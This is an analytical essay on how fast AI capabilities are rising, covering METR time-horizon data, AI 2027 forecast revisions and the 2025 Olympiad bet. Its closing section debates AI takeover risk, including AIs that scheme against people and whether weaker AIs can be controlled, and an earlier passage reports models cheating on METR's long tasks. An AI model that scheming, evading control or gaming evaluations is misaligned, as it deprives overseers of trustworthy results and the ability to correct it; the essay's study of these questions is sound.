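The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can keep working. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

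The central estimate of the original doubling time was 196 days, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. The horizons of individual models are less certain. METR (2026) wrote in March that the error is often a factor of two in both directions, because a model's measured horizon depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length.

### From an hour to a working week

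In January 2026, METR expanded its task set to 228 tasks (METR 2026). It added 73, removed 15 and corrected 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or opportunities to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

The first five rows of the table come from this revision. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, which used newer and longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that figure, citing The Information.

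| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
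| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as each model's time horizon. On the old tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 138 minutes, which implies a doubling about every six months. On the new tasks, the same two models' horizons imply a doubling in under five months. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the models themselves had not changed. Its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

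Cotra, who had joined METR since taking part in the 2021 debate, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours, and by March she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached the top of her range four months before the end of the year. She had started from the long-run trend and allowed for some acceleration, but less than occurred.

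By then the tasks were becoming too short to measure the models well. None took a person more than 30 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% at or beyond the end of the data, and a few results can move that point a long way, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting also lowered its estimate from 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

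METR (2026) then tried a cruder method. In June it gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to try to find an upper limit on what the model could do. It found none, and could conclude only that the results were consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". By the autumn METR was describing some models without giving a time horizon. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check, mainly because of the new model's performance on one task, training a small language model quickly.

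Cheating is another problem on the longest tasks. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal reports that the update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so a claim that an AI can do a week's work depends partly on how long METR's experts think the work would take.

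### A straight line or an accelerating curve

On the gradual reading, the chart shows AI progressing from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours and then days, with each stage useful to somebody before the next arrives. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought heavy spending on reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The actual horizon was about two hours on the tasks METR was then using. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps.

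The later figures contain no large jump either. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its time horizon, which put it less than two months ahead of a trend with a 3.6-month doubling time.

People who expect a sudden takeoff fit a different curve to the same data. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is faster than exponential, and the horizon becomes unlimited on a definite date. One argument for this curve is that long tasks may differ less from one another than short ones. A worker who can run a two-year project probably needs few new skills to run a four-year one, whereas going from ten-minute tasks to day-long ones requires planning, keeping records and noticing one's own mistakes. AI that speeds up its own development would shorten the doubling time further.

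OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Suppose its time horizon was 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. A working month, about 167 hours, is 2.06 doublings away. At a constant doubling time, AI would reach a one-month horizon after 2.06 × 3.6 = 7.4 months, in mid-April 2027. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the first takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24, and the remaining fraction about five days, for a total of 7.0 months, in early April.

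The two curves differ by only twelve days because they have had just two doublings in which to separate. Longer tasks separate them more.

| Task length | Constant doubling time | Each doubling a tenth shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2027 | April 2027 | 12 days |
| One working year | May 2028 | January 2028 | 4 months |
| Ten working years | May 2029 | July 2028 | 10 months |
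| Unlimited | Never | September 2029 | – |

The last date comes from adding up the series 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + …, which never exceeds 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months.

The forecast for the month-long task depends much more on errors in the starting figures than on the shape of the curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in the human times. It found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for.

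An error in the doubling time can distort a forecast even more. A forecast made this way in February 2025 would have started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and a seven-month doubling time. It would have put a 40-hour horizon in spring 2028 if the doubling time stayed constant, or in August 2027 if each doubling took a tenth less time than the one before. Models reached 40 hours in September 2026, earlier than either date, because the doubling time had already fallen to about half of what the long-run trend implied.

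This fall in the doubling time is the best evidence for the accelerating curve. Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But a single change of slope would produce similar figures, and two writers explained the change that way. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, like Popst, attributes the change to the scaling up of reinforcement learning, and adds that this would move the old trend forward by less than a year and then stop. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, also expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027.

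So far the doubling time has neither returned to seven months nor clearly continued to shrink. METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days in January 2026 and 129 in October, according to Metavert. If each doubling had been a tenth shorter than the last, adding several new models at the fast end of the trend should have lowered the estimate by more. The November figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is longer than January's 89 days for the period since 2024, but METR changed the tasks in between.

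METR prefers the exponential. It compared three curves using models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. That comparison predates most of the recent growth. As with Epoch AI's index, a curve that bends around 2024 and then grows steadily fits the later data about as well as any other.

This evidence does little to distinguish gradual from sudden takeoff. Both views allow for steady exponential growth up to tasks of about a month, and a believer in sudden takeoff can place the decisive threshold at any task length beyond the last measurement. The slope will be more informative than the date on which AI completes a month-long task, because an error that affects every model equally does not change the slope. After five more doublings, the next should take 2.1 months on the accelerating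 curve and 3.6 months on the constant one. On the accelerating curve, that evidence would arrive around November 2027, less than two years before the horizon became unlimited.

### Clean tasks, coin flips and real work

Critics most often object that METR's tasks are unlike real work because they come with complete instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company, and have answers that a program can check. METR agrees with much of this. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer with no background could do in two hours, rather than someone who knows the project. Its own studies found that AI did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. METR replies that horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically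 valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The tasks also resemble what AI companies train their models to do. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a model's result could depend on as few as 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and that developers deliberately improve those skills for commercial reasons. METR added 73 tasks in January, which makes each task matter less, but all of them came from a collection it was already using. Even if no one cheats, a field that developers concentrate on will improve faster than the ones they neglect, so its trend overstates general progress.

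In November 2026 METR added tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, said such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

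Critics also object to the 50% threshold because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty ones would distort the result. It adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Metavert reports that METR judged its strongest models in 2026 to have reached at least 16 hours at 50% and three to four hours at 80%. If that ratio of four or five holds, models will reach any given task length at 80% reliability about eight months after they reach it at 50%, and the trend will have the same shape.

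The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is uncertain. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* considers a simple model like the one Sinha and colleagues used, but with a constant chance of failure per minute instead of per step. In this model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 137 minutes would then imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 25 minutes.

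Part of the discrepancy may come from the logistic curve. METR found that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizons by up to 35%. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) explained in January.

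Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

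The best models crossed the easy stretch of the task-length scale between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about when the trend became steeper, so some of the apparent speed-up of 2024 could be an effect of the scale. This effect cannot explain the horizon's growth from one hour to twelve over the next year, because difficulty does rise with length in that range.

The largest reported gap in time horizons is between METR's tasks and the work that AI companies give their own models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from METR's chart. At 80% success, the internal horizons were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The chart implied roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. Naam also found that the gap widened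 between June and October.

These ratios are less reliable than they look. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he inferred their time horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible requests. If a fifth of the tasks that staff assign are impossible, no model can complete more than 80% of them. Naam discusses both problems and the possibility that Anthropic, which has released less data, is far ahead.

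Even so, other sources support a gap of this kind. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI's staff and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

The gap helps to explain why the economy still grows at its ordinary rate even though AI has a week-long horizon. What it implies for takeoff depends on its cause. If real work requires many different skills that AI lacks, AI will acquire them one at a time and the effects will arrive in stages, as gradualists expect. If models mostly lack one thing, such as judgement about which results matter, gaining it could let them put many abilities they already have to use within months. In METR's measure, only the few judgement tasks provide evidence about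 which cause is more likely.

### AI 2027's forecast and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate programming early in 2027 and have superintelligence by the end of that year. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next, then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on trends, war games, experts' comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

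The AI 2027 timelines forecast estimated when AI would automate programming by extending METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers. Its central curve was faster than exponential. The curve's shape matters most here because the required horizon may be years of work. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted.

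The scenario's curve projected a time horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. A reader of tdo's thread pointed this out in August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes. METR's estimates reached three to four hours during 2026, so the scenario was months early on this measure.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events across many measures and gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The aggregate was about 0.65, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, more data had raised the aggregate to about 0.75, and in August the forecasters put it between 0.7 and 0.9.

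At 0.65 of the scenario's pace, takeoff from automated programming to superintelligence would take about a year and a half instead of one year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is still far too fast for world output to complete a four-year doubling first. A low grade therefore shows that the scenario's dates were early, but it gives little support to gradual takeoff.

The forecasters revised their dates several times. Their main milestone was the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

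| When | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, medians somewhat later | – |
| Winter 2025–26 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 | Slower progress than the scenario, and a new model |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | "Superhuman AI researcher" likely in 2027 | Faster AI research at Anthropic |

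The first revision drew wide press coverage. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and reported a forecast of superintelligence around 2034. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several articles on the change, including one in The Guardian, contained substantial errors.

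The April revision shows how much the method depends on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because METR's new task set gave a faster trend. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's measurements don't determine this required horizon, but at a constant four months per doubling, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

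In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about whether to expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The forecasters added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and came to prefer the second. They also changed their model to allow for the time it takes to train a new AI with improved software, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

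Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of the acceleration they now inferred below 4%.

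The forecast dates had moved about two years later and then most of the way back, although the time-horizon trend had stayed fast throughout 2026. The move back relied on research speed, which METR's chart does not measure. METR had pointed out in January that converting a time horizon into a speed-up requires knowing how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

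## The Olympiad bet and the distance from village idiot to Einstein, 2025

The AI 2027 forecasters could revise their dates as new evidence came in, but two older predictions from the takeoff debate were fixed before the events of 2025 tested them. One was a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The other was a picture Yudkowsky drew in 2008, which put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky won the bet, and the same year he admitted that the picture had misled him about how long AI would take to get from village idiot to Einstein.

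### The terms of the bet

The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days and have four and a half hours each day. A full solution earns seven points, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Christiano wrote up the bet in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky didn't give a probability for that.

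Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on school mathematics because they could not agree on a test closer to takeoff. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the first, and expected the second only after people had faced the danger from AI. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end.

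Christiano scored the bet in bits. Each man's score depends on the probability he gave to what actually happened, and he later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

and if none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits

The stakes are lopsided because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would have surprised neither. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. Twenty such bets would yield about one bit on average. Christiano wrote that a larger portfolio of bets would have been better.

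Christiano had originally added that if Yudkowsky won, readers should double the weight they gave to Yudkowsky's views relative to his own. One reader thought a 5% increase was more reasonable, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote.

### What Christiano said a gold medal would show

Christiano also said beforehand that a gold medal might move him from a 30% chance of a hard takeoff to 50%. That shift, from odds of 3:7 to 1:1, implies a likelihood ratio of 7:3 in favour of sudden takeoff, or 1.2 bits. This is separate from Yudkowsky's one bit, which measures how well he forecast the contest.

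The ratio and Christiano's overall 8% together imply that he gave gold a chance of about 13% if takeoff would be sudden and about 6% if it would be gradual. By the same figures, four years without a gold medal should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

His reason was that a gold medal would suggest that "sociological facts and engineering effort" limit takeoff, rather than slow, smooth scaling. If a determined team can produce a large advance that could not be predicted from the general trend, a team might do the same with a more dangerous ability. He also thought a gold medal would be evidence that powerful AI was more likely to come soon, and that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

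Christiano listed several limits on what the bet could show. Companies had invested little in AI that proves theorems, so a surprise there would not show that progress jumps in crowded fields. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. A mathematics contest also would not show whether economically important uses of AI attract heavy investment before takeoff. His case for a gradual takeoff had rested mainly on the claims that the bet would barely test, so a ratio of 7 to 3 was a generous concession.

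He would move less far in the same direction if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. He would not move at all for a silver or bronze medal, which he thought much more likely.

### The results of July 2025

AI systems earned a silver-medal score at the Olympiad before they earned a gold. In 2024 two systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points. They needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for them.

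A prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45% just before the 2025 contest. Christiano explained in a note there how he would judge the outcome. The AI had to solve enough problems completely, without partial credit, and submit one proof for each. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible, and would trust that nobody had adjusted the system if the attempt came within a week.

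Google DeepMind met the main conditions. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the model solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. It worked in ordinary language within the time limit. The IMO's own coordinators marked its proofs but did not examine the system. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model that used no tools and whose answers three former medallists had marked.

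A third system, from the company Harmonic, used a different method. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that people translated the problem statements into a formal language by hand, and the system then produced proofs that a computer could check. It solved the same five problems as the other two systems, and none of the three solved the sixth.

Both men treated the bet as settled. A comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming", and Yudkowsky has said that he won. Christiano does not appear to have said publicly whether he changed his probability of a hard takeoff. His advance statement did not commit him to 50%, because he had promised a smaller change if the AI systems failed on the hardest problem, and they did.

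Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's but still not good. A forecast of 50% for gold would have beaten his by 1.6 bits, which is more than his margin over Christiano. One reader of the 2022 post gave 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Traders had the market at 40% or more that year. Both men therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, Christiano by more. Christiano wrote before the contest that public progress had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

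### An unusually easy set of problems

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about new abilities. An IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. But in 2025 Evan Chen, a coach of the American team who rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, rated five of the problems 25 or below and the sixth 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. The models solved the five fairly easy problems and failed on the sixth, which was much harder than any problem AI had solved.

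AI had already reached that level. In May, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether the new general models had caught up with AlphaProof.

The solutions also looked familiar. The third problem, the hardest that the models solved, can be done by trying the obvious steps, and their proofs took the same approach as human ones. On the first problem, the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show that removing a line from the side of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, which a person can see at once.

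Epoch AI thinks the real gain was in reliability. The models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a format that no program can check. Such reliability matters beyond mathematics because much valuable work is also hard to check.

Publicly available models were not far behind. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) notes that such models had failed to reach even bronze when researchers tested them on the contest's problems. Its own method, which has a model check and refine its proofs, reached gold. This suggests that software built around an existing model could supply most of the reliability the model lacked.

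Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned before the contest that the baseline was already high and that some results would generate hype without being very informative. Christiano had also expected luck to matter, estimating that an AI that could handle the easier and more mechanical kinds of problem would win gold in 10% to 20% of years.

However, he had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky with one year's problems, and he thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. The sixth problem in 2025 was one of these, and no model solved it. But two of the three winners were language models working in ordinary prose, which surprised people more than the medal did. In *thebayesian's shortform*, the forecaster thebayesian (2025) called Google's gold unsurprising because the problems were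 so easy, but was "pretty surprised" that a regular reasoning model could do it in the way OpenAI described.

The people who built that model were surprised too. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's attempt, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, by July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the result surprised even many researchers inside the company (quoted in Willison, 2025).

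This supports Christiano's reason for moving towards sudden takeoff, since a small team with an idea that few colleagues believed in got further than the company expected. But the idea appeared in the most crowded line of AI research, and two competitors reached the same score in the same contest by other methods, so no one gained a lead. Together with the failure on the sixth problem, this makes a ratio of 7 to 3 look too high. A ratio of 3 to 2, for example, would raise someone's estimate of the chance of sudden takeoff from 30% to 39%.

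Olympiad problems also differ from mathematical research. That July, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years.

### Yudkowsky's concession about the human range

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge intelligence because they compare humans only with one another. In his view, Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences. Both are much further from a chimpanzee than from each other, and a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. The whole human range is a short segment near one end of a scale that has room for minds far above Einstein's.

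Many readers took the picture as a forecast that a rapidly improving AI would cross the short segment between village idiot and Einstein quickly, so people would see a stupid machine one day and a superhuman one soon afterwards. In 2023 Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was spending longer near human level than he had visualised. In 2025 someone on social media wrote that the main lesson of recent years was that the "tiny gap" picture had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that I underestimated this distance".

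He attributed the mistake partly to youthful idealism, but immediately qualified the admission. He said the Olympiad bet was one of the few clear bets his peers had offered against him on this question, and he had won it. He put the distance from village idiot to Einstein at about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He also thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both of which OpenAI released in 2024.

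How long AI has spent in the human range depends heavily on this starting point. By December 2026, it is more than three and a half years if the count starts with GPT-4, in March 2023, but just over two if it starts with o1-preview. On the second count, AI took ten months to go from the village idiot to an Olympiad gold medal. Wei described progress in mathematics by how long the problems take the best people: about six seconds for grade-school questions, one minute for the MATH set, ten minutes for the AIME and a hundred for the IMO. According to Brown, AI companies were still reporting scores on grade-school questions in 2024.

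### Did the picture really fail?

Adam Scholl, replying to a critic of Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, said that the 2008 argument was about how far minds can surpass human intelligence. He argued that differences between people are little evidence of how large differences between minds can be, and that nothing since 2008 has changed that. The critic agreed and apologised for misreading the argument. Yudkowsky then told the critic that there was nothing to take back. He had meant that he himself was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. Scholl's defence therefore upholds the argument about how far minds can surpass ours, but not Yudkowsky's expectation about timing.

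Another participant thought it was too soon to call the expectation a mistake. The best language models had barely reasoned until December 2024, and within eight months two of them had won gold at the Olympiad. If AI reached Einstein's level in another couple of years, the distance from village idiot to Einstein would still look short.

This is fair by historical standards but not by those of the earlier debate. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a rise that would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard maths problem, and begun building a ring around the sun. Even counting from o1-preview, AI has spent more than two years in the human range. That is far longer than Alexander's month, and close to the longest period of "half-genius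 systems" that Yudkowsky said in 2021 he could imagine.

Another defence is that the delay comes from the way companies train language models. A model that learns to imitate human text can go from nothing to roughly human level in one training run, because the internet contains an enormous amount of ordinary writing. Nobody has a comparable amount of writing by geniuses, so progress then becomes very slow. On this account, an AI that learned in some other way might still pass quickly through the human range. In Byrnes's version of sudden takeoff, the decisive step likewise comes from a method other than language models.

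Greenblatt objected that the data show no such slowdown, since measures such as the time horizon kept rising after GPT-4, if anything more steeply than before. His opponent answered that these measures leave out the important contrast, which is that a single training run takes a model to human level in months, while each step beyond takes years of human research. On this view, a runaway AI would keep improving past human level in the same run. Greenblatt replied that performance on relevant measures rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power when developers use that power well, so he saw no special slowdown at human level.

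Part of this disagreement is about which stretch of time to look at, since almost any process looks sudden over a long enough period and smooth over a short enough one. But the imitation account does predict that progress should slow near human level and stay slow until the method changes. Epoch AI's index was almost flat for a year after GPT-4, as predicted, and imitation may explain that pause. It does not explain why progress in ordinary language models then resumed without any change of method, before reasoning models arrived. Reasoning models, which learn from checked answers as well as human text, improved faster still.

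One participant suggested that models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge. A person's rating in chess or Go improves far more after a thousand games than an AI's does, which suggests that current AI lacks some ability to learn from little experience. If so, an AI with both the knowledge and that ability could improve very quickly. Another replied that developers had hardly tried to make game-playing AI learn from few games, because it can so easily play more against itself. Larger networks also learn more from each example, and game-playing programs are perhaps a hundred times smaller than language models, which are ten to a hundred times smaller than the brain.

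Both arguments assume that intelligence is one quantity, which the record makes doubtful. AI can already do some kinds of tutoring better than the least capable professionals, but it still cannot replace even weak performers in many jobs that require months of independent work. A model may be past Einstein in one respect and below the village idiot in another, so there may be no single date on which AI enters or leaves the human range. One person in the discussion concluded that takeoff had already begun, in an uneven form that nobody had modelled. Others held that it had not, because economic output shows no sign of it, and that the years since 2022 are therefore no evidence of its speed.

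That last reply defends claims about what happens after AI can improve itself, but how long AI would stay near human level was a separate question. Christiano had expected it to stay there for years on many tasks, while Yudkowsky had made no firm prediction. If, for illustration, a stay of at least two years had a 90% chance under Christiano's view and a 50% chance under Yudkowsky's, the observation favours the gradual view by 1.8 to 1, a little less than one bit of evidence.

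### Whether extra years near human level matter

Conceding those years might seem to weaken Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. People debated this in 2025 in the comments on *The Problem*, an essay in which his institute, MIRI, argued for halting the development of superintelligence. One passage implied that once AI can do a narrow task at all, it soon far surpasses humans at it. Greenblatt objected that this usually takes years and sometimes decades.

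A defender of the essay agreed that the wording was hyperbolic. Chess programs took about forty years to go from roughly human level to far superhuman, and Go programs took about eight. But he thought the change was sudden in one sense. Suppose a job requires recognising dogs with less than 10% error, and skilled people manage 5%. The best program of 2012 could not do it, but those of 2014 or 2015 could, and they were immediately faster and cheaper than any person and never got tired. He proposed rewriting the passage to say that humans usually become unable to compete "within just a handful of years".

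Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that this change would substantially complicate the case for an AI takeover. If AIs about as good as people at programming, research and computer security exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, everyone will see that AI matters. Researchers can study how those AIs become dangerous, test remedies, and use the AIs to do safety research and guard against stronger AI. These weaker AIs may be dangerous too, but people can probably control them.

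Shlegeris did not think a few extra years made the world safe, and still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. One critic of the essay estimated that three years with AI near human level would make a takeover about a third as likely. A defender doubted that anyone could predict such a period well enough to rely on it and preferred a halt because it would help in the widest range of cases.

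Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to destroy it. Lessons from the harmless young dragon are useful only if they still hold for the adult, and the city cannot test whether they do without risking its own destruction. He argued that it makes no difference whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, or whether the city raises a hundred dragons with different owners, because at some point people must move from a situation where they can survive mistakes to one where they can't.

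Shlegeris agreed that no plan removes all risk from that crossing, but said this did not mean the plan would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, and whether a plan carries over depends on which conditions change. An AI might become willing to scheme against people long before it was strong enough to win, and researchers could then catch it and test remedies. Or it might become willing only long after it surpassed people at everything, and they would have very capable and honest help in the meantime. The dragon analogy is alarming largely because it rests on the assumption that an AI becomes willing to scheme at the same time as it becomes strong enough to win.

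Yudkowsky expected many things to change at around the same time. In his hypothetical example, there are two dozen differences between the safe situation and the deadly one. Researchers see early signs of twelve and think of six more, but nobody foresees the last six. Those six cause a third of the safety measures to fail, and everyone dies. Another participant objected that the remaining two thirds should be plenty.

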